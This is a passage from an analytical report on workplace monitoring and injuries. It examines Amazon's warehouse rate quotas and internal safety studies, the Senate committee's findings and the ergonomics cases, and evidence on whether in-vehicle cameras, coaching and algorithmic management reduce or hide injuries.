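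*Unknown idle time* is time when a worker is inactive without a reason that Amazon accepts. It starts to count once it adds up to 30 minutes. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 minutes of it in one morning, which the software measured correctly. When the manager asked for an explanation, the worker said it was several trips to the toilet. The manager excused only 14 minutes, for walking there and back, and gave a written warning for the other 34.

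Each week, Amazon also compares each worker's rate with the rates of others doing the same job in the same building. It may discipline the slowest 5%, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. Somebody is always in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. In 2020, Amazon limited this discipline to people who also worked at half the expected rate or less. That limit would spare most of the slowest 5%, but the committee could not establish whether it still applies.

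Junior managers have targets too. One told the committee that she had to find and coach the "bottom performers" a certain number of times a day. One question in her audit software is whether the worker takes less than one second to read the screen.

A Safeway warehouse also often tracked workers' toilet, meal and rest breaks "down to the minute" to enforce its quotas, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

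### When the safe way is the slow way

Amazon tells workers to use a step stool for high shelves, to get a second person for anything between 50 and 100 pounds, and to keep their hands between mid-thigh and mid-chest when they lift. Workers told the committee that they couldn't follow these rules and still work at the required rate.

Suppose a picker takes 12 seconds per item, or 300 items an hour. One item in 20 is on a high shelf, and fetching and climbing a stool to reach it adds 20 seconds. This raises the average to 13 seconds per item and lowers the rate to 277 items an hour. A colleague who stretches on tiptoe instead stays at 300. If most people stretch, the picker who uses the stool drops down the weekly ranking, and the scans don't record the stool as the reason.

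A two-person lift slows both workers, since the helper has to leave another station and may build up idle time there. One worker told the committee that her managers denied her help with a 90-pound item stuck in a conveyor belt and told her to hurry up. She lifted it alone and was left with three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

A camera on a building site flags a roofer who skips the harness, but the warehouse system doesn't record whether a worker used the stool, so it can give a worse score to someone who followed the safety rule. The employer controls the pace, which is the hazard here, while the worker has to choose between risking injury and risking discipline. If the workers are right about how often this happens, the system shifts responsibility from the employer down to them.

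Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because it bases them on what the team at a site achieves in a week, adjusted for factors such as the season. That protects workers from a target that nobody can reach. But if most of the team skips the stool when reaching high shelves, the team's average includes the time they saved, and the shortcut becomes part of the standard. Amazon could check this by filming a sample of high shelves for a week and comparing stool use with the rates.

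### Primary and secondary causes

A former regional safety manager told the committee that after an injury, warehouse managers reviewed it and gave it a primary and a secondary cause. The primary cause was usually structural, such as unstable equipment or a station that makes people reach too high. The secondary cause was usually about the worker, such as a "failure to operate within personal limits".

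This improves on Heinrich's either-or coding in one respect, because two fields let a manager record both the bad shelf and the bad lift. But anyone who strains a shoulder by repeating a movement has gone beyond a personal limit, so the wording of the second field fits every such injury and doesn't identify anything the worker did wrong. It does suggest the inexpensive remedy of telling the worker to be more careful. The former manager said that in practice Amazon expected workers to adapt to hazards and then blamed them when adapting led to an injury.

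He also said he once told warehouse leaders that the volume and pace of work were a safety hazard, and they laughed and told him "the pace is what it is". This is one man's account, but a count of how often managers entered each cause, and which cause the remedy addressed, would show whether he described a general practice.

Amazon does fix some hazards. Most of its recorded injuries (57% in 2023) are musculoskeletal disorders, meaning damage to muscles, tendons, joints or nerves, often from strain. In June 2022, Amazon studied a redesign of one conveyor-loading job that had caused 255 of these injuries in nine months. The company had created the job without consulting its own ergonomics engineers. Also in 2022, it installed new stations for another job, which it expected to cut the risk factors for back injuries by up to 53%. The dispute is mainly about whether Amazon will also slow the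 work down.

### Project Soteria

In spring 2020, early in the pandemic, injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon set up an internal team, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors, including how much weight people lifted, how fast they worked and their disciplinary record.

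That spring, Amazon had stopped automatic write-ups for slow work and given workers unlimited unpaid time off until May. Soteria concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Each extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

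The team asked Amazon to keep the write-ups switched off while it studied them further. Leaders refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". Soteria then calculated the fastest rate that would keep injuries constant. It estimated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only if Amazon made seven other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600% in unpaid time off. Another of the seven was a large increase in write-ups, which contradicts the team's own finding that write-ups raise injury risk and makes the model's combined estimates hard to trust.

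Soteria proposed writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon made that change in October 2020 but later went back to 5%. The committee therefore overstated its finding when it wrote in its summary that Amazon made no policy changes in response to Soteria.

In 2021, Soteria also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington State. Pickers who spent at least a quarter of the shift on another job had 50% fewer musculoskeletal injuries. Their picking rate fell from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for about three months, so chance could explain much of the injury result. Still, the trial is a reason to doubt that making a job safer always slows it down.

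In 2022, the team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot container reached a worker. A separate internal analysis that year had found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but a weak correlation or none at several other types of site.

### Core AI and "frailty"

Amazon's head of workplace health and safety asked Core AI, another internal team of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to check Soteria's work. Core AI analysed data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found no statistically significant evidence that speed causes injuries. Workers who averaged 250 units an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100.

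Core AI suggested that some people work slowly and get hurt more because they have less skill and more "frailty", which it defined as an "intrinsic likelihood of injury". Statisticians use "frailty" for any difference in risk between people that their data don't explain, so the word is less insulting than it sounds. But Core AI's explanation still attributes the injuries to the workers rather than the work. Core AI advised against piloting the longer pause, and Amazon dropped the pilot.

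Amazon instead tried short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for workers in their first six months. The meetings show videos about lifting, stretching, food and breathing. Amazon concluded that the extra meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries in this group, and it may be right. But meetings rank low on the hierarchy of controls, and having robots arrive ten seconds later protects workers whether or not they remember the videos.

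To decide on the pause, Amazon also needed to know what happens to the same worker when the pace changes, but Core AI compared fast workers with slow ones. The frailty theory could explain why a strong 25-year-old picks faster than a 60-year-old colleague and gets hurt less, but both of them may still be safer at a slower pace.

### How a harmful pace can make fast workers look safe

Core AI matched each worker's rate to injuries on the same day. It acknowledged that some people report an injury only after they have slowed down because of it. The committee interviewed a man in Pennsylvania who used to pick 212 items an hour, hurt his shoulder unloading boxes, and months later could pick 55.

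Suppose 1,000 workers all start at 250 items an hour. The pace strains 100 of them, who slow to 100 items an hour, and 50 of those then report an injury. The other 900 keep up the pace, and 45 of them report one.

| Group (invented figures) | Workers | Items an hour on the day | Injuries | Share injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strained and slowed down | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Kept up the pace | 900 | 250 | 45 | 5% |

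The speed of the work caused the strain, but an analyst with only same-day data would conclude that slow workers are ten times as likely to get hurt and that working fast protects against injury. If the warehouse had run at 200 items an hour and strained only 40 people, 20 of them and 48 of the other 960 would have reported an injury, for a total of 68 instead of 95.

Real warehouses also have slow workers who aren't in pain, such as new workers or those with a difficult mix of items. Suppose 800 of these join the 100 strained workers in the slow group, and 5% of them get hurt, the same share as the fast workers. The slow group now has 40 + 50 = 90 injuries among 900 people, or 10%. The fast workers' rate is half that, which is close to the gap Core AI found. So one strained worker in every nine slow workers would be enough to produce that gap, even with no difference in frailty.

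Core AI could still be right, because real frailty could produce the same figures. Turnover would make it even harder to distinguish the two explanations. If the pace hurts some workers so badly that they quit, the fast workers who remain are the ones whose bodies could cope, a pattern that epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect.

The same problem weakens Soteria's finding about write-ups. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get written up for it, and report the injury the following week. Injury risk would then appear to rise after a write-up even if discipline did no harm. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified that he was concerned Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors. His concern is reasonable because the study covered the spring of 2020, when so much about work was changing. The time-off result also has a weakness, since a worker with time off available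 can rest a sore shoulder at home and never report it.

### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, a third internal team, Project Elderwand, estimated the load on the lower backs of pickers at robotic warehouses. It set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after allowing for an hour of breaks. The average picker was doing 2,398 repetitions a shift, and some sites went above 3,000. Workers who spoke to the committee had targets of 350 an hour or more, at least 62% above the limit.

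It is unclear how many injuries the limit would prevent. Elderwand estimated that it would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The average picker's repetitions would fall by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. But Elderwand also found that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, 458 fewer items would cut the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The committee quotes both figures without comparing them.

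Elderwand proposed enforcing the limit through software that already showed workers a 30-second prompt every hour to stretch or breathe. The software would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break. The team planned to start with a trial to look for effects on operations, and said the trial would be too small to measure injuries.

Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but a company witness in the Washington case explained that the software could not enforce the limit. The trial therefore showed that this tool didn't slow people down, not whether slower work would have prevented back injuries. The committee points out that Amazon could have lowered the expected rate instead. Amazon kept the 30-second prompts, although according to one of its own documents they had not reduced musculoskeletal injuries.

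### What Amazon says in reply

Amazon called the Senate report "wrong on the facts". Its main argument is that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as deliveries got faster, but they fell. It says deliveries got faster because it keeps goods closer to customers and has cut the number of steps, not because it pushes people harder. This is plausible. If so, next-day delivery isn't proof of a brutal pace. But delivery speed would then also be a poor measure of how fast pickers work, so a fall in injuries as deliveries got faster doesn't show that the pace is safe.

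Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used it. In ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, spokesperson Kelly Nantel said that one team had explored a causal link between pace and injuries, and another had found the results invalid. The committee objects that Core AI's report, as Amazon supplied it, assessed only the proposal to slow the robots, not those about discipline and time off. The report also came two years after leaders rejected the first proposals, and the reason given in the 2020 documents was productivity, not poor method.

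Amazon presents Elderwand as one of its regular safety reviews and lists other improvements, including adjustable stations and software that directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height. It says the software reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. It also says the games on workers' screens, which advance faster when someone works faster, are voluntary and not meant to speed people up. The committee quotes a statement in an internal audit tool that workers who play them become 20% more productive.

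In response to other accusations, Amazon says it compares itself with similar employers. It says its wellness centres offer only first aid and don't delay outside treatment or hide injuries, and that a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors. It also says most of its North American fulfilment staff work in climate-controlled buildings. Workers can report hazards anonymously, and in 2023 the company acted on more than 200,000 suggestions and reports from one app.

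Amazon also objects that 135 interviews cover about 0.018% of its frontline workforce. How the committee found the interviewees matters more than how many there were. It invited workers to come forward, nearly 500 did, and people with a bad experience had more reason to respond. The interviews are good evidence that managers sometimes refuse workers help with a lift, but not of how often this happens.

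The committee's report has other serious limits. One party's staff wrote it, and Sanders had largely reached a conclusion before they began. The opening letter to Amazon's chief executive, which the Senate HELP Committee published with the company's documents, already accused Amazon of decisions that "actively harm workers". Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no emails. Only eight concerned the internal studies, and none contained the underlying data, so the staff could read the conclusions of Soteria and Core AI but couldn't check them. Amazon says it provided thousands of pages, which is consistent with a count of 285 documents.

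### What the injury figures show

American employers must record injuries that need more than first aid or lead to time off or lighter duties. The committee calculated Amazon's rate of such injuries from the company's own filings and compared it with the official average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, the comparison Amazon prefers.

| Year | Amazon, recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers | All large warehouses |
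|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon says its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and the table shows a fall within a point of that. But nearly all of the fall came in 2020, the year Amazon suspended write-ups for slow work. The rate rose again in 2021, after the write-ups returned, and by 2023 it was only slightly below the 2020 level. This pattern fits Soteria's explanation, and it also fits any other explanation that depends on the pandemic. The committee adds that 2019 was an unusually bad year, 24% worse than 2017.

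The benchmark Amazon uses also includes its own warehouses. The company ran 168 of the country's 255 large warehouses in 2023 and employed nearly 80% of the people who worked in them. The committee instead compared Amazon with all warehouses it doesn't run and found that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average, and that its delivery operations had a rate of 6.3 in 2023, against an industry average of 9.7. Each side chose the comparison that suits it, and neither comparison shows the cause, because a warehouse with twice the injury rate might have a faster pace, a heavier mix of goods or newer staff, or might report injuries more honestly.

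A comparison within Amazon avoids some of these problems. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Ars Technica, describes an April 2025 study in *ILR Review*. Severe injuries were 40% lower at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but minor injuries linked to repeated movements were 77% higher. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) also reports the study and raises the concern that robots could set the pace of work.

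Frailty alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. If the robotic sites had frailer staff, they should have had more severe injuries as well as more minor ones. It seems more likely that robots take over some of the heavy lifting and long walks and leave people with faster, more repetitive work. Robotic warehouses may also differ in other ways, such as their age or the size of the goods they handle, so this is evidence about the job as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of pace.

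The researchers also read Reddit posts by Amazon warehouse workers, who described work at robotic sites as physically easier but more mentally draining because of the repetition and speed. In 2021, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, surveyed nearly 1,000 Amazon workers online, who said robots had sped up the work and raised the risk of injury. The coalition isn't a neutral pollster, and people who post on Reddit aren't a random sample, but both groups of workers linked robots to a faster pace.

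### The ergonomics cases against Amazon

Regulators have tried to prove in court that Amazon's work is hazardous. Washington State issued four citations in 2021 and 2022 over warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner, and classed the Kent violation as willful. The state's Department of Labor & Industries suggested height-adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each process in *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*.

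Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals dismissed all four citations in July 2024. *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), published by the retail trade group Washington Retail, reported that Pfeifer called Amazon's safety programmes robust and found no substantial link between its high injury rates and specific jobs. Amazon's summary, in Insurance Journal (2024), was that the state lacked sufficient evidence that the pace was hazardous. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reported that the board upheld the decision that October and that the department planned to appeal to the superior court.

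This ruling is the best support Amazon has, because the judge heard weeks of testimony from both sides, including on Soteria, while the Senate staff mainly heard one side. But the state had the burden of proof, and its failure to prove that the pace is dangerous is not a finding that workers' frailty explains the injuries.

The federal cases against Amazon ended in a settlement. OSHA had inspected ten of the company's sites from the summer of 2022. Phillips and Paulsen (2024), in *OSHA reaches largest-of-its-kind settlement with Amazon over hazardous working conditions*, place them in seven states, from New York to Idaho. Trials were due to start in January 2025, but in December 2024 the US Department of Labor announced that Amazon would pay $145,000. That was more than 90% of the original ergonomics penalties and equal to about two minutes of Amazon's 2023 profit of $36.9 billion.

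The duties in the agreement matter more than the money. Amazon must assess ergonomic risks every year at the sites it covers, appoint an ergonomics lead at each one, test engineering controls, and let workers raise concerns anonymously. This puts the duty to act on the company, in line with the hierarchy of controls. The department also lists changes Amazon had already made at various sites, including adjustable stations, new conveyors, mats and job rotation. None of them limits the work rate, although OSHA had earlier recommended fewer repetitions at several warehouses. The agreement was to last two years, until December 2026, and either side could seek to end it after one.

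Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members in New York got the state to investigate their warehouse after a series of injuries.

### A trial that would separate pace from frailty

Amazon holds most of the data that could settle the dispute. Its scans show how fast each person worked in every hour, and workers bring many injuries to its first-aid rooms early. An analyst could compare each worker's pace in the weeks before their first complaint of pain with their pace in earlier, uneventful weeks. Since this compares people only with themselves, differences in frailty between workers wouldn't affect the result. The analyst would also need the rate Amazon expected of each worker, which Core AI didn't have. Core AI suggested that people with high targets may rush and get hurt more per item.

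This method would work best for sudden strains. Damage that builds up over years doesn't start in a particular week, so a trial would be better. The pause between robot containers suits a trial because software sets it, so workers in pain can't put themselves in the slow group. Amazon could introduce the pause at ten randomly chosen warehouses and leave ten similar ones as they are.

At the 2023 injury rate, a warehouse with 1,400 full-time workers has about 92 recorded injuries a year, so each group of ten warehouses would have roughly 900. A 10% reduction would mean about 90 fewer injuries, around twice the difference that chance alone would typically produce. Warehouses vary, and only some jobs depend on the robots, so a real trial would need more sites or a longer run. It should count first-aid visits as well as recorded injuries, in case the pause changes what people report. It should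 also measure output, because the pickers in the rotation trial ended up faster than they started.

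## Whether monitoring prevents injuries or draws effort away from hazards

Amazon defends its warehouses partly by pointing to a falling injury rate, and employers who install cameras and sensors make much the same argument. The argument matters because a device that saves lives might be worth having even if it sometimes flags workers unfairly. Most figures from building sites and warehouses lack a control group or rest on disputed comparisons. The evidence from vehicle fleets is better because researchers gave feedback to some drivers and withheld it from others.

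### The NIOSH trial

The most careful of these studies is NIOSH's *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), which followed 625 drivers at 20 sites from 2012 to 2014. Some were technicians who drove pickups to oil and gas sites, and the others delivered refrigerated goods to convenience stores. All 315 vehicles had one camera facing the road and one facing the driver. The system saved a 30-second clip when a vehicle braked hard, swerved or made another sudden movement.

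The cameras ran in every vehicle throughout, and the groups differed only in the feedback that drivers received.

| Period | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | Warning lights | Lights and coaching | None |
| 3 | Lights and coaching | Warning lights | None |
| 4 | None | None | None |

The light on the unit stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In the coaching periods, supervisors also watched the worst clips with each driver in private, ideally in the same week. Every site, including the control sites, displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined results.

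The camera vendor's staff scored one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day from 0 to 4, looking for about 60 behaviours such as texting or running a stop sign. Bell and colleagues counted a score of 3 or 4 as risky driving and measured the share of clips that showed it, not the number of clips. This matters because drivers learn to "drive softer". A driver who brakes more gently sets off fewer recordings but may still be texting, and an employer who only counts recordings could mistake the drop for safer driving.

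In these results, an odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of a risky clip fell further in the first group named than in the second. Coaching plus lights had an odds ratio of 0.52 against the control group and 0.61 against lights alone. Lights alone had a ratio of 0.86 against the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.43, so they may have helped, done nothing or made things worse.

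The underlying counts suggest a smaller benefit from coaching than the published odds ratio of 0.52. Risky clips fell from 10.5% to 6.0% at the coached sites and from 12.6% to 9.8% at the control sites, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.72. The published figure is almost exactly the square of 0.72, and two other results in the paper are also close to the squares of the raw figures. This would happen if the statistical model had added the improvements of the two coached groups together instead of averaging them. If so, the effect is still statistically significant, but coaching cut the odds of risky driving by about 28% relative to the control group, not 48%.

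The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. In the final period, risky clips fell to 4.8% at the coached sites, compared with 10.6% at the control sites. Drivers wore seat belts more often during coaching, but afterwards the difference from the control group was no longer statistically clear.

The trial has some weaknesses. Only the oil and gas company's sites were assigned to groups at random. Bell and colleagues also had to discard 16% of the clips because a camera was blocked or out of position. They acknowledge that this could have biased the results, for instance if the drivers in those clips drove differently from the rest.

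### Why coaching seems to do the work

The cameras detected risky driving at the control sites too, so detection alone can't explain the difference between the groups. The test wasn't quite fair to the lights, though, because they reacted only to harsh manoeuvres, while the risky driving counted from the clips also included things like phone use, which the lights couldn't sense. Newer AI cameras can recognise a phone and alert the driver to put it down, but the trial ended in 2014, so it can't show whether these alerts work without a supervisor.

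A test by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, summarised by the federal trucking agency (FMCSA, 2016), supports the same conclusion, at least for speeding. The monitor had no camera but gave drivers spoken warnings. Speeding violations fell by 37% in the first two weeks of warnings, but by the end of the test, when managers had largely stopped coaching, speeding was almost back to its original level. Seat-belt violations fell by 56% and stayed down, so warnings may be enough for a habit that takes the driver almost no effort to change.

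Virginia Tech later ran a longer study of 354 drivers in seven fleets. Drivers had one month without feedback, nine months with monitoring and coaching, and two months after the researchers removed the system. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), coaching worked better when it came within a week of the event and less well when it was sporadic. Severe events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another, and were even lower after the system was removed. The article, which reports on a conference talk, gives figures for only those two fleets, so the other five may have done worse.

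Speeding seems harder to change than other behaviour. Samsara, which sells fleet cameras, reports that among its customers phone use fell by 84% in six months but speeding by only 4%. Drivers gain little by holding a phone, but speeding lets them finish earlier or make up for a delay at a warehouse. Monitoring may therefore work best on behaviour that the job doesn't reward, though other explanations are possible. *Evaluation of an In-vehicle Monitoring System*, a National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence report on a small pilot in 21 oilfield pickups, recorded a 60% fall in speeding.

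It is also unclear what coaching changes. The sessions in the NIOSH trial were private, and Bell and colleagues didn't know what supervisors said or whether drivers faced penalties or rewards. Drivers may have learned better habits or feared for their jobs. Or a supervisor may have found out that drivers answered the phone because the dispatcher kept calling, and asked the dispatcher to stop. That change would have counted as an improvement in the drivers, even though the employer had removed a hazard. The published results don't show whether schedules, routes or equipment changed.

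### From fewer risky events to fewer injuries

The vendor didn't score collisions because of concerns about liability, so the NIOSH trial can't show whether coached drivers crashed less often.

An earlier FMCSA-funded study did count collisions, but there were only seven. Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi's *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations* tested the DriveCam camera at two trucking companies. Drivers spent four weeks with the camera but no feedback, then 13 weeks with a warning light and coaching. Safety-related events per 10,000 miles fell from 1.9 to 1.2 at one company (37%) and from 4.0 to 1.9 at the other (52%).

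The evidence for those percentages is weaker than they suggest. The study had no control group, and Hickman and colleagues describe both effects as small. The results are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not for worsening. On the more usual two-sided test, the p-values would be about 0.10 and 0.07, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

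Three of the seven collisions happened in the four weeks without feedback, when the drivers covered a fifth of the total miles. The collision rate per mile was much higher than in the coaching weeks, but if coaching made no difference, three or more of the seven would still fall in the weeks without feedback by chance about 15% of the time.

Hickman and colleagues begin with a statistic much like Heinrich's: in a federal study of truck crashes, 87.3% of the critical reasons that investigators assigned to the truck driver were driver errors. Researchers who start from that figure have good reason to test whether coaching drivers helps, but they are less likely to test whether later delivery deadlines would help too.

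FMCSA's test of the monitor without a camera used a measure closer to injuries, combining crashes, near-crashes and unintentional lane departures. Warnings and coaching did not significantly change it. About 85% of the seat-belt violations had happened in parking lots, and 93% at under 15 miles an hour, so much of the improvement in belt use came where a serious crash was least likely. Belts save lives at higher speeds, so the case that flagging a behavior prevents injuries is strongest for belt use.

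Other flags have a weaker connection to harm. A driver who brakes hard may have just avoided a child in the road. NIOSH's *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems* advises employers to look at patterns over time instead of single events. Its topics for future research include whether drivers who brake hard more often are in more crashes. Companies were coaching drivers over hard braking before researchers had established that link.

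### Vendors' figures and a study still under way

Camera makers report much larger benefits. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* describes Samsara's analysis of 2,600 fleets, in which crash rates at companies using its two-way cameras fell by 37% in six months and 73% in 30 months. Samsara has a financial interest in this result. The comparison also has obvious problems, since companies that buy the full system may already care more about safety, and those unhappy with it may have left before the 30 months ended.

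Samsara's own figures also suggest that its customers were improving safety in several ways at once, not just by installing cameras. Their federal scores for drug and alcohol violations improved by 83%, and their vehicle maintenance scores by 35%. Dashcams can't test drivers for drugs or fix brakes. Some of the fall in crashes is probably real, but the cameras can't account for all of it.

The trucking industry's research institute, ATRI, is collecting data that should be more useful. In June 2026, it asked carriers to supply figures by July 24 for a study of driver-facing cameras (ATRI, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have published results yet. ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects each carrier's mileage, crashes, injuries, deaths and violations for one year before the cameras and one year after every truck had them. It also records which other safety technology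 the carrier installed and when, which could help separate the cameras' effects from those of things like automatic braking. A separate survey will cover carriers without cameras, so there may be a comparison group.

Carriers choose whether to take part, and those with good results have more reason to. The form has a question about whether they use footage for coaching or for discipline, but none about changes to pay, delivery schedules or routes. If crashes fell at a carrier that bought cameras and also started paying drivers for waiting time, the study could not show which change helped.

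### Behaviour-based safety and injury counts

Researchers have studied behaviour-based safety for much longer than AI cameras, and many of them counted injuries. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York assessed a 2006 review of 13 such studies in factories, mines, shipyards, construction sites and a bakery. Injuries or accidents fell by 2% to 87% across the 13 studies, and the decrease was statistically significant in eight.

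These results are more consistent than one would expect if the method did nothing, but the studies were of poor to marginal quality. Twelve of them only compared injuries before and after the programme. Companies often start a safety programme after a bad year, when injuries would tend to fall back towards normal anyway. Studies that found no improvement may also have gone unpublished. All 13 programmes included training, so it's hard to credit any improvement to observation and feedback alone.

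How these programmes compare with changes to the workplace matters more for the question of displacement. Hickman and colleagues cite a 1993 review of 53 studies in which behavioural programmes produced the largest average fall in injury rates, nearly 60%. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, instead found that measures aimed at a group or the whole organisation prevented more accidents than measures aimed only at individuals. Combined programmes worked particularly well when they included engineering controls or removed the hazard.

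The Campbell review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, drew on few sources for most types of measure, and the reviewers couldn't check whether unfavourable studies were missing. *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers*, from the US government's ODPHP, summarises a Cochrane review which found that regional safety campaigns, training and inspections may not reduce injuries, but that subsidies for replacing scaffolding and broader safety campaigns run by a company may. Cochrane rated the evidence as very low quality.

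Together, the reviews give moderate support to the hierarchy of controls, but they don't show that monitors lead employers to choose the weaker measures.

### Retraining or repair

Amazon's decision to hold more safety meetings instead of testing a longer pause between robots is the best-documented case of an employer choosing the weaker remedy. But Amazon also redesigned some jobs in the same period, so its record is mixed. ConstructAI's construction figures don't show which kind of remedy employers chose, because they count clipped harnesses and new guardrails in the same total.

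Sorting the actions that follow incidents by their level in the hierarchy of controls could show how common this is, but the share that are engineering controls could be misleading. A hypothetical company investigates 100 incidents a year, repairs something after 30 of them and retrains somebody after the other 70. It then installs cameras, which record 400 events a year. The company still makes 30 repairs but now coaches workers 370 times, so the share of engineering controls falls from 30% to 7.5%.

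Repairs have dropped from 30% to 7.5% of the company's safety actions, but only because the cameras have added coaching. The company is fixing as many hazards as before. To show that coaching displaced repairs, one would need evidence that the company made fewer repairs than it would have without the cameras, or that repairs took longer.

Monitoring could easily draw effort away from hazards. At 20 minutes each, 370 coaching sessions take supervisors more than 120 hours, and the fleet managers in FMCSA's test couldn't or wouldn't keep up with the coaching they had agreed to do. If the same supervisors are also supposed to inspect edges and follow up with contractors, they won't have time for all of it. A company that hired extra staff to do the coaching would avoid this problem.

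### Injuries that workers don't report

Fear of discipline could make monitoring look more effective than it is, because workers may report fewer of their injuries. In another invented case, a warehouse has 20 injuries a year and workers report 16 of them. After managers start disciplining people over flags from the monitoring system, injuries fall to 18 a year, but workers report only nine. Recorded injuries fall by 44%, although actual injuries fall by only 10%.

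The steelworkers made this kind of accusation against DuPont, and the same effect would distort the 13 studies in the 2006 review if workers in them stopped reporting minor injuries. In Manuele's insurance figures, small claims fell about five times as much as large ones. We would expect this pattern if workers hid minor injuries, since a crushed hand is much harder to hide than a sore wrist, but also if safety programmes were better at preventing minor injuries than serious ones.

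Cameras could also show safety managers near misses that drivers would never have mentioned. Clips can't replace reports, though, because a driver who is afraid of the consequences won't explain that the brakes felt soft or that the depot had set an impossible schedule. The employer would lose information that could prevent another incident.

Researchers could compare injuries in company records with injuries that workers report anonymously, before and after monitoring begins. If recorded injuries fell much faster than anonymously reported ones, workers would probably be hiding injuries.

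### What European workers report

Surveys avoid part of the problem because workers answer an interviewer instead of their manager. For *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (2026), Müller, Danailova and colleagues analysed telephone interviews with 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland, held in spring 2022. *Algorithmic management* means using software to do part of a manager's job. The interviewers asked about three forms of it: monitoring, automatic allocation of tasks or shifts, and ratings by third parties such as customers.

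About 28% of the workers said their organisation used digital devices to monitor them personally, and 5.4% reported an accident or injury in the previous year that their work had caused or made worse. Monitored workers had 14% higher odds of reporting one, after adjustment for age, education, work stress and other factors. Starting from a risk of 5.4%, that would mean roughly seven more workers in every thousand reporting an accident or injury. Monitoring was also the only one of the three associated with higher odds of all five health problems in the analysis, which included stress and fatigue.

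The link between algorithmic management and accidents varied a lot by country. Müller and colleagues estimated it separately for 29 countries and found a statistically significant effect only in Greece and Sweden. With each additional form of algorithmic management, the odds of an accident rose by 27% in Greece and 51% in Sweden. Across 29 countries, one such result could easily appear by chance, which might explain the result for Greece, but the Swedish result is too strong for that. They suggest that national safety rules may explain the differences between countries, but the survey can't confirm it.

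The survey also can't show that monitoring causes accidents, because each worker was interviewed only once. Employers may install more monitors where the work is already dangerous. Müller and colleagues grouped the workers into ten broad sectors, one of which combines shops, transport, warehouses, hotels and restaurants. A warehouse worker probably has both more monitoring and more injuries than a hotel receptionist, so the job itself could explain part of the link. The question also covered more than safety monitoring, so the answers will include software that only tracks productivity.

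The analysis may also understate the harm. Müller and colleagues adjusted for time pressure because people under pressure get hurt more. But if monitoring makes people rush, the adjustment removes the resulting injuries from the estimated effect of monitoring. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of the same survey that linked each step up in algorithmic management to 16.5% more health problems. Müller and colleagues found increases of 6% to 11% in the odds, and their adjustments may explain some of the gap. Bowdler and colleagues want studies that follow the same workers over time, which would show whether accidents rise after monitoring begins.

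Accidents were linked much more strongly to working conditions than to algorithmic management. Each additional source of stress, such as time pressure, bullying or a lack of control over one's work, was associated with 53% higher odds of an accident, compared with 7% for each additional form of algorithmic management.

### How strong the evidence is for each link

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
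| Coaching with video reduces risky driving | One controlled trial and several weaker studies | Shown, over periods of months |
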